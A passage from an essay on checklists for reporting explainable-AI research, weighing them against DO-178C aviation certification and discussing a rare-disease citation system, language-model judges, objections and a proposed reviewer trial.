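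A more basic problem is that the best models were barely more accurate than a program that always guessed "low". In the main dataset, 897 of 1,215 patients had low blood sugar, so that program would be right 73.8% of the time, and the best models reached 74%. With fewer inputs and more patients, guessing would give 69.6%, and the best models reached 70%. Rotbei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their models with a simple baseline, but cite the explanations' clinical plausibility as a reason to trust the models. Another table suggests that one model found 44% of high blood sugar cases, so it may have learned something. But the rates in that table imply an accuracy of about 78%, which doesn't match the reported 74%.

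A reviewer who saw only that the plausibility item was satisfied would learn nothing about any of this.

### Present or adequate

Both papers supply evidence for their answers. Whether the evidence is good enough is a separate question, and aviation has long treated it as one. DO-178C is the standard used to certify aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a preprint that promotes his own framework for AI documents, gives a secondary account of the standard and of the official guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. On his reading, the existence of evidence doesn't make it sufficient. Evidence has to:

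- support the particular objective it is cited for;
- survive review by somebody other than the person who produced it;
- agree with the project's other records;
- come from a process with enough rigour and independence for the danger involved.

The standard has five levels of assurance, and software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident faces the strictest demands.

The citations in the rare-disease system illustrate the difference. Every PubMed number in its output belonged to a real paper, so the evidence was present. The team then had a language model compare 200 statements with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. It found that 53% of the abstracts directly supported the statement, 46% neither supported nor contradicted it, and 1% contradicted it. Ahmed and colleagues summarise this as 99% "claim-support agreement", which counts every citation that doesn't contradict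 its statement, so an irrelevant paper would usually pass. The 53% may be too low, because a full article can support a statement that its abstract omits. But the 46% included two papers that one of the neurologists had flagged as retrieval errors.

In the wheel example, "faithfulness tested: yes" shows only that evidence exists. That evidence is adequate for the claim if the team tested the version operators will see, on faults like those in the claim, with a method an unfaithful explainer would fail. For a claim about safety, someone outside the team should also be able to repeat the test.

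DO-178C also requires developers to trace each requirement forward to the code and a test, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Forward tracing suits a paper, since authors could link each claim in the abstract to the test behind it. Backward tracing is less useful, because an extra experiment does no harm. Zietsman describes a related rule for the software tools used in certification. If a tool moves to a new environment, the applicant has to show that the earlier approval still applies. Likewise, a team that retrains its detector should have to show that its old checklist answers still hold.

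This comparison is limited, partly because DO-178C, like the European space standards, doesn't suit software that learns. A certification authority can also demand the evidence and refuse approval, whereas a journal reviewer often sees only the paper.

### Objections

The most common complaint about checklists is that they turn into box-ticking. The ARRIVE trial and parts of the two CLIX-M papers support this. One response is to ask for a specific result that could be wrong, such as "46 of 50 planted causes", instead of a "yes" that takes no effort to write. This makes empty answers easier to spot, though authors can still stretch a result to fit an item.

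Small teams may also lack the time or people to complete a checklist, though many answers are facts they already know, such as the version of the detector, and they can write "not done" where that applies. Experiments with users take far more work. Ahmed and colleagues estimated about 90 minutes to score 24 outputs, so the neurologist who scored all 72 needed around four and a half hours. When a mission has four operators, researchers can't often ask them for that much time. A checklist that requires disclosure doesn't require the experiment, but a small team has reason to fear that reviewers will punish an honest "not done" and accept a rival's vague wording. Journals can reduce this unfairness only by asking everyone the same questions.

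Confidential mission data are a harder problem. ESA withheld the channel names from its telemetry benchmark, and a commercial operator may not want to publish its faults at all. Authors could drop the claims that depend on withheld data, or an independent assessor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish a verdict, much as certification authorities examine evidence that the public never sees. Readers would have to trust the assessor, which is worse than seeing the data but better than having only the authors' word.

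Others worry about exploratory work, such as a student testing a new explainer on synthetic telemetry. The four-answer scheme doesn't require the student to have a flight processor, provided the paper claims only that the explainer works on synthetic telemetry. The worry is still reasonable, because reviewers may count the gaps and treat the total as a grade. Logullo and colleagues found that researchers do this with other checklists. An editor would have to forbid such totals.

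Finally, some items don't fit some methods. Khan's satellite scheduler explains a rejected order by listing the conflicting constraints, so a test that deletes input features in order of importance makes little sense for it. Researchers can deal with this by answering "not applicable" and giving a reason. Otherwise, they may report something else, as Ahmed and colleagues did for the robustness item. Their system didn't have several explainers to combine, so the item had no natural answer.

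### Remedies and how to test them

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Page references | Each answer points to the passage that supports it | Exposed weak answers in one CLIX-M rating; no comparison with a rating that lacked them |
| Independent rating | Someone outside the team checks the answers against the evidence | An experiment with language models as judges, but not with reviewers of papers |
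| Strongest supported claim | Authors state in one sentence the most that their evidence shows | None in the studies described here |

Page references help only if somebody checks them, which could be the independent rater's job. The rare-disease study includes an experiment on what such a rater needs. Three language models scored the system's answers for verifiability from 1 to 5, along with answers that the same underlying model had written without sources. Judging from the text alone, they gave the system's answers an average of 4.59 and the answers without sources 4.34, although the latter contained only two PubMed numbers across 36 cases, both for unrelated papers. After the models received a report on which citations existed and were relevant, the average for the answers without sources fell to 1.38, while the system's average barely changed, at 4.65. Agreement among the models rose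 from −0.09 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The report practically gave the judges the right answer, so the size of the change isn't surprising. The first round is more worrying because it suggests that a judge who can't check the evidence may reward text that only sounds well supported. All three neurologists noticed the difference without the report, so people may do better, at least in their own field.

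Independent raters won't agree on everything. When two senior neurologists scored the same 11 answers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.79 for verifiability but −0.09 for safety in the hands of a non-specialist. Items that depend on judgement therefore need at least two raters, and the paper should report where the raters disagreed.

A statement of the strongest supported claim would be easy to try. The wheel paper would include one sentence stating that claim, and a reviewer would write another from the methods and results without seeing the first. If the paper's sentence said "helps operators" and the reviewer's said "runs on archived telemetry", the editor would know to ask about the difference.

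A trial could measure whether any of this makes reviewers more accurate. Researchers would write several short papers on the wheel detector, some with abstracts that claim more than the evidence shows. They would randomly give reviewers either the paper alone or the paper with completed checklist answers, and ask which claims the evidence supports. If the answers raised the share of reviewers who spot an exaggerated claim from 40% to 60%, about 97 reviews of papers with exaggerated abstracts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would also need papers with accurate abstracts, because a reviewer who distrusts every abstract would catch all the exaggerations.
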